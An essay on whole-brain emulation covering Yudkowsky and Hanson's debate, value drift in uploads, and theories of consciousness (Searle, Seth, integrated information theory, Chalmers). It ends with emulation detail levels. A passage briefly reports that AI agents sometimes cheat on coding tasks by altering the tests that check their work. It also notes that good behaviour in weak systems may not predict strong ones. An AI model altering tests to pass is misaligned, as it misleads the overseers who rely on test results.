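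Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if a mind's design involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, a number with about 300 million digits. Anyone who claims that all AIs will be kind, or that all will be hostile, is making a claim about every one of these designs. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI won't share human values unless somebody makes sure it does.

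But we can't infer how likely a good outcome is from the size of the map. *Counting Arguments and AI* makes a similar objection to the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which prove that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems would matter only if people drew their problems at random, which they don't, and engineers don't draw minds at random either. The map shows that good values aren't guaranteed, but to estimate how likely they are, we need to know how engineers choose.

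Yudkowsky's map of possible minds is a point in favor of emulation, because a faithful copy of a person starts inside the circle of human minds. To object to emulation, he needs other arguments to show that this is a bad place to start, or that the copy wouldn't stay there.

### Minds that work for unknown reasons

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One of Yudkowsky's posts, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", describes a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because nobody knows how they solve problems. Yudkowsky answered that people's ignorance is a fact about them, so it can't be what makes the network work. The man then suggested duplicating a brain neuron by neuron, because brains are the only things we know to be intelligent.

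Yudkowsky groups this plan with others, such as waiting for the Internet to become intelligent or typing a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer, because he thinks they all let people believe they can build an intelligent machine without explaining intelligence. He concedes that copying the brain would eventually work, and that evolving an AI from scratch would too, although that might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he objects that the makers would have no grounds for predicting a good result, and that for all they knew, the AI would "go out and slaughter orphans".

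Hanson replied that some systems may be just a mass of details, which people can master only by learning them. Anyone counting on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights arrive, and Hanson didn't find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in time. He was right, but a project with a deadline needs the insights both to exist and to be found in time.

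The worry about prediction is weaker for a copied human than for other machines that nobody understands. Yudkowsky himself explains that people evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works for humans but misleads them about everything else. Colleagues who had known a woman for thirty years would have a decent idea of how a faithful copy of her would behave, at least at first. They would be much less certain once somebody altered the copy.

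### Birds and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky told the same man that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow manage it. You need the concept of lift, which shows how something can fly without being much like a bird. Marr used feathers to make a point about explaining perception, whereas Yudkowsky's point is about engineering.

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler points out that water filters are not scanned kidneys, the Hoover Dam is not a copy of a beaver dam, and submarines don't look much like fish. He is happy for engineers to take hints from the brain, but he objects to the idea that the first intelligent machine will come from scanning and emulating someone's brain.

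Tyler's best argument compares emulating a brain to emulating an old games console. People write console emulators because the games are complicated and the console is fairly simple, so a modest amount of work lets them reuse a lot. Tyler thinks most of the brain's complexity is instead in the small parts that an emulator has to reproduce, because its large-scale structure mostly grows out of those parts as they interact with each other and the environment. A brain also has no clean division between the program and the machine running it. The argument goes a little too far, because a scan would also carry over a lifetime of learning that would not have to be recreated. But the oxytocin cells and slow molecular changes that Byrnes describes do suggest that building the emulator would be most of the work.

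Tyler also doubts that anyone would pay for it. Until emulation works, it has no products to attract money. The organisations best placed to fund intelligent machines, such as search-engine companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, mostly want huge systems with superhuman abilities, not one more human-sized mind. Tyler also argues that nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot with human ambitions. Hanson's copied contract lawyers are a fair answer to some of this, since employers already pay for human-sized minds. Tyler further suggests that emulation is mainly a public relations exercise, but this is a guess about people's motives and has no bearing on whether the technology would work.

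The comparison with flight has a more serious weakness. An aeroplane only has to fly, so its designers didn't need to reproduce a bird's care for its chicks. If people wanted a machine that cared about chicks but couldn't say what caring consisted of, copying the bird would look much more sensible.

### Enlarging a bird

Some people hope that uploads would gradually make themselves more intelligent, giving humanity superhuman minds it could trust. In his chapter, Yudkowsky asks separately whether this is likely and whether it is desirable, and warns readers not to get attached to an option they may not have.

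Yudkowsky's main doubt is about upgrading an uploaded brain. Brains didn't evolve to be modified. Their parts work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to bring on a disorder such as schizophrenia. An upgraded upload might therefore be more intelligent but no longer sane. Yudkowsky compares the job to turning a living bird into a Boeing 747. Engineers would have to enlarge the bird in stages until it was as big and fast as the aeroplane, without ever killing or hurting it. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks it would be easier to build the 747 from scratch, and the engineers would need to understand aerodynamics either way.

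Hanson thought modest improvements would be fairly easy. He expected an emulation project to try many shortcuts, check each time that the emulation stayed sane, and soon cut its running costs by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could do this without understanding the software well enough to write their own AI, and that anyone who could do it could also upgrade the uploads. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. His argument seems stronger for the early savings, because modellers can find out by trial and error that a detail doesn't matter, but leaving out detail won't make an upload wiser.

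Yudkowsky also doubted that uploads would arrive before AI. He argued that by the time researchers could scan a brain in enough detail to run it, they would have spent years studying excellent pictures of its circuits and doing all they could to work out the algorithms. Later critics objected to emulation research for this reason. He was probably too optimistic about what people can learn from pictures. The 2017 fruit-fly wiring diagram, for example, didn't settle how flies detect motion. But some of the tools for uploading and improving a person would be enough to build an AI, so AI would probably still come first.

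### Whether human values would survive

Even an accurate copy that nobody upgraded would live in circumstances no human has experienced. According to Yudkowsky, the laws of physics allow a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one, which would experience a year of thought in 31 seconds. He told Hanson that emulations would belong to "the modified-human family", meaning that they would have the usual human faults, including resentment of exploitation, and that many clever people who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. Copying adds to this danger because a thousand copies of one person have the same weaknesses.

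Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, explained how quickly things could change. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that a project has spent on improving its emulations, *h* the amount of hardware it has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The better the software gets, the higher *e* becomes, so *e* depends on *s*:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

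If *e* stays constant, knowledge accumulates steadily. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and if *e* rises faster still, knowledge grows faster than exponentially. Once an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, a government with enough server farms could run millions of them. Humans would then have very little time to notice if the emulations' values were going wrong.

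Uploads might also change their values on purpose. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* counts the ability to modify one's own motivations as an advantage that a digital mind would have over a human. Someone might remove boredom, then grief, then guilt. Each edit could seem sensible at the time, but it would also change the person who decides on the next one.

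Shulman thought that emulations who saw this danger could guard against it, for instance by voting on decisions and enforcing the results. Their makers could also save an early copy and consult it later. But some of the obvious precautions raise a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that AI developers should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. An upload would be a strong candidate for such consideration. Resetting it whenever its opinions drifted would be disturbing in a way that resetting ordinary software is not. Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in experiments on willing volunteers, or on oneself, although a volunteer may no longer be willing after the first edit.

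### What a copied person already has

People who favour emulation reply, with good reason, that a decent person already has human values, and nobody knows how to specify those values for a machine. Turing admitted that nobody could write down a complete set of rules for how people should behave. A copied brain would contain whatever produces the behaviour, so nobody would have to write the rules down. Yudkowsky grants that a kind human starts out with all the moral and architectural complexity behind a decision we would call friendly.

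Yudkowsky hoped to avoid writing a list of values through another approach, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes they turned out to share. Somebody would have to define this procedure precisely enough for a program to follow. An upload with a thousand subjective years to read, argue and reflect would carry out a rough version of it on itself, without anyone having to define it. The upload might not be sane by the end, but a mistaken definition could be just as disastrous.

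One of Yudkowsky's arguments against Hanson also supports emulation. Hanson expected emulations to leave humans alone because both groups would depend on the same property rights and laws, which the emulations would need to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky objected that self-interest isn't enough, because economies depend on people's inborn sense of honour and group morality. AIs with no inborn regard for living beings, he argued, could easily agree to cut humans out of the system. If he is right, that is a strong reason to want the new minds to be emulations, which would already have those feelings. Hanson thought that even an AI merely modelled on emulations would allow "more reliable value matches".

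But this reply depends on the copy accurately reproducing the instincts that shape what people care about, which Byrnes expects to be especially hard to explain. If modellers got these slightly wrong, they might produce someone clever and persuasive who had no conscience. Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the original. Shulman warned that a group with noble intentions could gradually become brutal once it held power over the whole world, and there is little in history to suggest otherwise.

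Though his tone sometimes suggests more certainty, Yudkowsky wrote that he had no great confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might change jobs if someone found a better method. He chose AI mainly because he expected enhancement to come too late.

### AI that nobody copied or designed

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks, which companies train first to predict human writing and then to give good answers and complete tasks. They fit neither plan, because they aren't copies of anyone's brain and nobody designed the algorithms inside them.

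In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour, and it has since grown well beyond that.

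This strongly supports Yudkowsky's and Tyler's view that engineers could build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Tyler was also right that a search-engine company would be among the leaders, and that a machine could learn quickly if its training data were on the internet. Other predictions in his essay look worse. He thought it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out much like human intelligence, but systems trained on human writing can hold a conversation and argue about ethics. He also expected the first powerful machines to complement people rather than compete with them, but today's systems do work that programmers are paid for.

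The idea that people must understand intelligence before they can build it has held up badly. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied, "You can build things you don't understand", and gave machine learning as the example. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this in 2006, when he wrote that the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand to build an AI. But he had also compared early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists, and neural networks later succeeded. He has since acknowledged that this kind of AI advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

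His warnings about safety have held up better. In 2006 he described a worst case in which researchers spend decades perfecting powerful techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI but couldn't be used to build a friendly one without redoing all that work. He named neural networks as an example, because their users can't tell how they reach a decision. Companies can train a system to behave well most of the time without a theory of how it works, but AI agents still sometimes cheat on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests meant to check their work.

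Even an agent that never cheated wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky. In Hanson's 2008 summary, Yudkowsky's position is that an AI's values "when weak" are a poor guide to its values "when strong". Testing today's agents can't settle whether he is right.

Training has also changed the argument about specifying values. Supporters of emulation could once say that only a human brain contained all the complexity of what people care about. AI models have since learned a lot of it from text, without anyone having to define it. But a model that has learned what people value can still fail to act on it, as may happen when it cheats on a task. An upload of a decent person would have the knowledge and, if the copy was good, the motivation too. Emulation still has this advantage, although nobody is close to being able to use it.

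### From designing AI to halting it

In 2010, the institute's main approach was still to promote Friendly AI, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, who thought a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky now wants such a treaty. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the institute campaigns for one.

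Yudkowsky joined Sandberg and two other veterans of the same futurist mailing list in an online debate in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers have moved to "black box" methods that he thinks make it nearly impossible to give an AI the right goals. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

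The reviewer at Mindplex, who openly favours advanced AI, answers that people are black boxes too. That is true, but people have a lifetime's practice at predicting other people and have much the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky's description is also a little too strong now that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere can trace some of a language model's reasoning.

Emulation has no obvious place in this programme, though human enhancement does. Mindplex's account of the debate doesn't mention emulation as a way out, even though Sandberg was there. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification, cites Yudkowsky as suggesting amplification as a main way to survive, or the main way, once people have delayed the building of AI for a while. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2006, when he turned to AI because he expected enhancement to take too long.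 A treaty that held AI back would allow more time for enhancement.

He is still sceptical of plans to merge people with AI or to use AI to improve their brains, and some of his old worries apply to any strong form of enhancement. In 2006 he asked how much damage a malicious enhanced human could do, and his first thought was that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

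## The case that a simulated brain would not be a conscious mind

An emulation might do everything the original person did and still experience nothing. Something is conscious, in the sense used here, if it feels like something to be that thing. It presumably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, an emulation that is conscious in this sense is a mind emulation.

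Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material fills that role, so they expect a detailed enough copy to be conscious. Their opponents think the material or the physical layout of the machine matters.

### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against functionalism in 1980. He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's. The man understands neither the questions nor his answers, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

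Some researchers replied that the program could instead simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is essentially whole-brain emulation. Searle answered by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He said the man could in principle memorise the whole system and work it in his head, still without understanding Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's "causal properties", its power to produce mental states.

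Searle denied only that running the right program was enough for a machine to understand. He expected a manufactured nervous system to think if it was similar enough to ours, and he left open whether a different chemistry could also produce thought.

The water-pipe thought experiment is less convincing than it looks, because no single neuron understands Chinese either, so we shouldn't expect to find the understanding in a single valve. A man who could operate 86 billion neurons in his head would also be so unlike anyone we know that our intuitions about him aren't very reliable.

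Searle's more popular argument is that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, so a simulated brain shouldn't produce a mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation leaves out the moving air and water that make up a hurricane, but it keeps the pattern of steps that makes up addition. We would have to know whether minds are more like hurricanes or calculators before we could know whether a simulated mind is a real one, and Searle assumes the answer.

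### Seth's case that consciousness needs life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives reasons to think that minds are like hurricanes, which a computer can simulate without producing wind or rain. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that running a program does not supply. In the version Seth published in 2025, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

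Seth first questions whether a program could capture everything relevant about a brain. In a digital computation only the order of the steps matters, so a computer could pause for an hour between two steps and still get the same answer. A brain depends on exact timing, and perhaps also on electric fields and drifting chemicals. The same program can run on different computers only because they use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, which suggests to Seth that they don't work this way. If brains compute at all, their computations may be what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal", meaning inseparable from the hardware that performs them.

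Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its guesses when they are wrong. On this view, what we see is the brain's best guess about the world. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as heart rate, and uses these predictions to keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are predictions of this kind, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas sight presents us with objects in space.

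This self-regulation extends to single cells, which, unlike a car factory, constantly rebuild their own parts and membranes. Some of a neuron's spikes may both send a signal and protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth connects the cell's upkeep with perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things maintain themselves by keeping their prediction errors low. He acknowledges that scientists still dispute the theory's larger claims.

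A thorough emulation could include a simulated body whose cells burn simulated sugar, but the computer would keep running whether those cells lived or died. Seth would say that none of this is metabolism, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

Seth explains persuasively why human experience is so closely tied to the body. But an emulation with a simulated body would make the same predictions for the same purpose, and it isn't clear why the body has to be real. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, note that a functionalist can treat self-maintenance as a feature of our consciousness rather than of consciousness in general. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

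The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Experimental evidence for this would link consciousness to metabolism more directly, but it wouldn't be decisive, since cutting a computer's power also stops its calculations.

The philosopher Ned Block uses a memory experiment, which Mandelbaum describes in *Everything and More*, to argue for a biological view of consciousness. People briefly see three rows of four letters and can then name only three or four of the twelve. But if a cue picks out one row just after the letters vanish, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. They seem to have seen all twelve letters but can report only a few. This is hard to explain with global workspace theory, a functionalist theory in which a mental state is conscious when it is available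 to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning.

Even if Block is right about the letters, this is weak evidence against emulation. A functionalist could reply that every row was available until the cue selected one. A good emulation would also copy the brain's visual circuits, so it would have the same gap between what it processed and what it could report.

### A small system and the computer that simulates it

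Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon, but it makes consciousness depend on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as starting from five features of any experience: it belongs to its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. According to the theory, whatever physically supports the experience must have matching features.

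To apply the theory, researchers work out how a system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. They then find the division of the system that weakens these limits least. The amount by which it weakens them is called φs. If some division doesn't weaken them at all, φs is zero and, according to the theory, the system is not a single whole. A set of parts with a higher φs than any overlapping set is called a "complex", and the theory holds that only a complex can be conscious.

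The amount of consciousness in a complex is a second quantity, Φ. Groups of parts within the complex have causes and effects of their own, called distinctions, and where these overlap they form relations. Each distinction has a value φd and each relation a value φr, and Φ is their sum:

Φ = Σ φd + Σ φr

Marshall and colleagues say the theory explains why people can be conscious without a cerebellum, even though the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex. Its circuits work largely as separate modules, so they don't form a large whole. The theory also inspired a clinical test in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The test is good at distinguishing conscious patients from unconscious ones, but it doesn't measure Φ, and supporters of other theories say those theories can also explain its success.

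*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a small system and a computer that simulates it. The small system has four units, P, Q, R and S, which switch one another on and off. The computer has 117 units of the same simple kind, arranged into a clock, a program store and registers. Four of these units hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S. The program specifies which state follows each of the sixteen possible states. The computer needs eight updates to work out each step, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the small system for as long as both run.

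| | Four-unit system | 117-unit computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of states | The original | Identical, at eight updates per step |
| Is it a single whole? | Yes | No: φs = 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ, in the theory's own units | 391.25 | At most 6 in each complex |

If the theory is right, the four-unit system has a tiny amount of experience and the computer as a whole has none. The researchers then had the computer simulate another four-unit system with a very different causal structure, but the computer's fragments hardly changed. So even if the fragments feel something, it has nothing to do with what the computer is simulating.

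Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. Tononi and Christof Koch had already made this point in *Consciousness* (2014) by noting that a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes further and argues that a computer simulating someone's brain wouldn't genuinely exist as one thing and so couldn't cause anything, which would mean that an upload wouldn't be the author of a novel it wrote.

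The example doesn't quite test brain emulation. The computer meets Sandberg and Bostrom's formula in one way, since its registers pass through the same states as P, Q, R and S in the same order. But the register for P doesn't act on the register for Q as P acts on Q, because the stored rules determine the next state. Chandaria and colleagues therefore say the two systems behave alike but run different algorithms, so a functionalist could also judge them differently. An emulation that modelled each neuron's effect on its neighbours would be a fairer test. But Marshall and colleagues expect the same verdict on any program, because an ordinary computer sends everything through a few central components, which break the computer into fragments.

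These calculations show what the theory implies without showing that it is true. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, by the same reasoning, a large enough version of a simple error-correcting circuit would be vastly more conscious than a person. Tononi replied with a fourteen-page defence of what he called "the conscious grid". Anyone who finds a conscious grid absurd has little reason to trust the theory when it rules out a conscious emulation.

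### What different hardware might change

Tononi's theory allows for a conscious emulation on the right machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The obvious candidate is neuromorphic hardware, in which many physical parts operate in parallel and signal to one another somewhat as neurons do.

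Nobody has shown that this would work. Marshall and colleagues propose to model a small neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. They might find that the computer has almost no causal structure of the relevant kind, a rich structure unrelated to that of the simulated system, or a rich structure that matches it. The calculations will be hard because they cannot rely on the bottlenecks that fragment an ordinary computer, which also allow mathematical shortcuts. The number of possible states doubles with each added unit, and 117 units already have about 10³⁵.

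If the theory is right, the same emulation could be conscious on one machine and not on another. Suppose an upload normally runs on neuromorphic chips, and its owner moves it to ordinary servers for a night to save money. It would have no experience that night, but it would behave as usual and report the next morning that it had felt fine. An upload would also lose some of the advantages of software, because it couldn't run on just any free server and stay conscious.

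Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level at which each theory places the important features. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to emulation.

| What consciousness depends on | Example | Could an emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | Behaviourism | Yes, if it behaves as the original did |
| Information processing | Global workspace theory | Yes, if it reproduces the right processing |
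| Physical causal structure | Integrated information theory | No, but one on neuromorphic hardware might be |
| Self-maintenance | Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not; the machine might have to be alive in some sense |
| Interaction between body and surroundings | Theories of the embodied mind | Perhaps with a robot body; a simulated one is more doubtful |

Some theories span more than one of these levels. For example, a few researchers think consciousness lies in the brain's electromagnetic field. Engineers design ordinary chips to suppress stray fields, so if these researchers are right, an emulation would need hardware that produced fields in the right pattern to be conscious.

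### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument on the functionalist side. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation, down to a fine enough level, have the same experiences. The argument goes roughly like this:

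1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you, with the same organisation down to single neurons, could have no experience at all.
2. There could then be a series of cases between you and the copy. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replace another, and continue until no neurons are left. Your behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere in the series, your experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
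4. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make the difference between full experience and none.
5. If your experience fades, there is a stage at which you see only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that you see bright red. You are alert and reasoning normally, yet you are badly wrong about what you are experiencing. This is hard to believe too.
6. So the silicon copy probably has experience after all.

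A second version aims to show that the copy's experience would also be the same as yours. In it, surgeons install a silicon duplicate of part of your brain, with a switch that changes which of the two is in control. If the neurons gave you red and the chips gave you blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make your experience alternate between the two colours. You wouldn't notice, because noticing would change your behaviour, which the duplicate would leave unchanged. Chalmers finds it very implausible that your experience could change like this without your noticing.

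Block thinks the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, your experience would change as the surgeons worked, and you might not notice. People do miss large changes in front of their eyes, but usually because they are attending to something else. The person in step 5, by contrast, can attend to the colour for as long as they like and still get it wrong. So step 5 is plausible, although it won't persuade someone already convinced that silicon can't be conscious.

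Other critics reject step 2, arguing that nobody could make the chips. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If the chips fell short, the patient would start to behave differently, and we would have no reason to expect their experience to stay the same. Seth adds that we can't learn much about the real world by imagining a chip that may be physically impossible.

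Chalmers's principle could be true even if no such chip is possible. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen explains that the principle is consistent with natural laws under which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, we could learn nothing useful about silicon from the principle. Mogensen also offers a reply that grants that the chips are possible, but it relies on an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious brain activity. Mogensen considers this assumption the reply's greatest weakness.

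The difficulty of making chips matters less for emulation because a chip inside a living brain has to deal with real nitric oxide, while an emulation only has to calculate where simulated nitric oxide would go. This leaves open how much of the chemistry an emulation must include to behave correctly. If it did behave correctly, critics could no longer say that silicon can't do what neurons do. They could still say that the surgeons' series is impossible, in which case Chalmers would lose the intermediate steps that connect the brain to the copy.

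Even if the series is possible, it ends with a head full of separate chips, each wired to its neighbours, and Tononi could agree that such a brain might be conscious. Most emulations would instead run as a program on shared processors. We can extend the series to reach that case. Surgeons could replace each chip with a radio link to a small computer that calculates the same response, and engineers could then merge the computers one by one into a single machine. The person would behave the same throughout. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on the replacement story to question the view that ordinary computers can't be conscious, but it doesn't reject Tononi's theory outright.

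A supporter of that theory has to say that experience disappears at some point during the merging, although nobody could tell when. This is about as hard to believe as Chalmers's fading colours. But these steps are less like anything that happens in a brain than his are, so our sense of what is believable is less reliable here.

### What six neuroscientists think

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) collects the views of six researchers at this MIT brain research centre. Jeffrey Brown and Davy Deng, both doctoral students, mainly discuss feasibility. Brown points out that scientists don't have a full list of the human brain's circuits and don't agree on how accurate a model needs to be. Deng thinks researchers should start with the roundworm. Its wiring diagram hasn't been enough to emulate it, so he wants to add the chemistry of each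 connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Neither argues that a working copy would lack experience.

Ila Fiete, who runs one of the institute's laboratories, is the most hopeful and thinks consciousness transfer could be possible. Researchers in her field have had some early success at inferring what neurons do from a connectome, but in circuits they already knew something about. She doesn't know whether this will work for a whole brain, where they mostly lack that knowledge.

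Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could emulate a brain with present knowledge. He also thinks that a map of every neuron wouldn't easily explain why we feel anything, although he adds "never say never". Catherine Liang, another doctoral student, says emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised, which she treats as an open question. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral researcher, accepts that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious. She doubts that anyone could check, because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness, and a measure that worked on people might not work on machines.

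All six people are from one institute, and three are from Fiete's laboratory, so their views don't show what neuroscientists in general believe. None of the six rules out a conscious emulation, and their most definite doubts are about whether anyone can build one.

### How to treat an emulation while the question is open

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. The original person would have said yes, so an accurate copy will say yes too, whether or not it experiences anything. An accurate copy of a mouse will likewise flinch when it is injured in the simulation, whether or not it feels pain. Some people already worry about virtual flies, and nobody has a test that could show them the flies don't suffer.

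Misjudging whether machines are conscious could have serious consequences. Chandaria and colleagues warn that if people wrongly treat machines as conscious, they may spend money and care on them that humans and animals need. Legal rights for the machines could also stop developers from monitoring them closely. If people wrongly treat conscious machines as unconscious, they could create a class of digital slaves, who might suffer in huge numbers because software is easy to copy and can run fast.

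One way to compare these risks is to multiply the number of copies by the probability that they are conscious. If that probability is one in ten, a thousand copies in pain count for as much as a hundred people in pain. But nobody knows what probability to use. When Chandaria and colleagues tried different assumptions about today's language models, their estimates ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Many theories would give an emulation a higher probability because it would reproduce the brain's own processing, but the estimate would still depend heavily on which theory one accepts. The multiplication can also give absurd results. With enough copies, even a one-in-a-million chance of consciousness would outweigh the interests of everyone alive.

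Sandberg has proposed a simpler rule, that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get roughly the same protection as a laboratory mouse. This seems sensible, partly because some of the protection would be easy to provide. Researchers could switch off the simulated pain pathways whenever an experiment didn't need them, without the side effects of a painkiller. Early emulations may need particular care, since a faulty model of a mouse could be in distress and unable to show it.

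The rule could also undermine one reason for emulating animals, which is to experiment on fewer live ones. If a virtual mouse requires as much paperwork as a real one, some laboratories will keep using real mice, which almost certainly can suffer. Regulators could reduce this problem by being strict about pain and more relaxed about ending a run, because a saved copy can start again.

Liang lists further questions that human emulations would raise, including consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds. A person can consent to a scan, but the copy will have its own interests as soon as it starts running, and it may not want the job the original agreed to. Jasanoff asks what would make such a life satisfying or purposeful, and how it would escape digital versions of suffering and death.

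Sandberg's rule makes sense for deciding how to treat a copy that already exists, because being polite to an unconscious program does little harm. But it would be dangerous for someone deciding whether to become a copy. If a person gives up a living brain on the assumption that the copy will be conscious, and the assumption is wrong, their conscious life ends, and the copy will still tell the family that the procedure worked.

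## Which level of description an emulation needs

Questions about how to treat an emulation, or whether to become one, assume that somebody can build a copy that behaves like the original. Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail such a copy would need. Modellers could describe a brain as a few hundred modules that exchange information, as about 10²⁶ atoms, or at many scales in between. Their choice affects what they have to scan and how large a computer they need.

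### Eleven levels

At the 2007 workshop in Oxford, John Fiala proposed a scale of levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Each level from 4 to 10 adds something to the one before it. The last two columns give Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimates of what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
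|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and the ways the mind processes it, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Brain regions | About 100,000 regions and the connections between them | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3. Populations of neurons | The average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
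| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are, and the inner geometry of the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
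| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

Coarse models, near the top of the table, need the most understanding. To write a level 1 model of a person, somebody would have to know what every part of the mind computes. Fine models need much less theory, but a level 10 model needs the type and position of about 10²⁵ molecules. Moving from coarse to fine models replaces a small amount of very complicated information with a huge amount of simple information.

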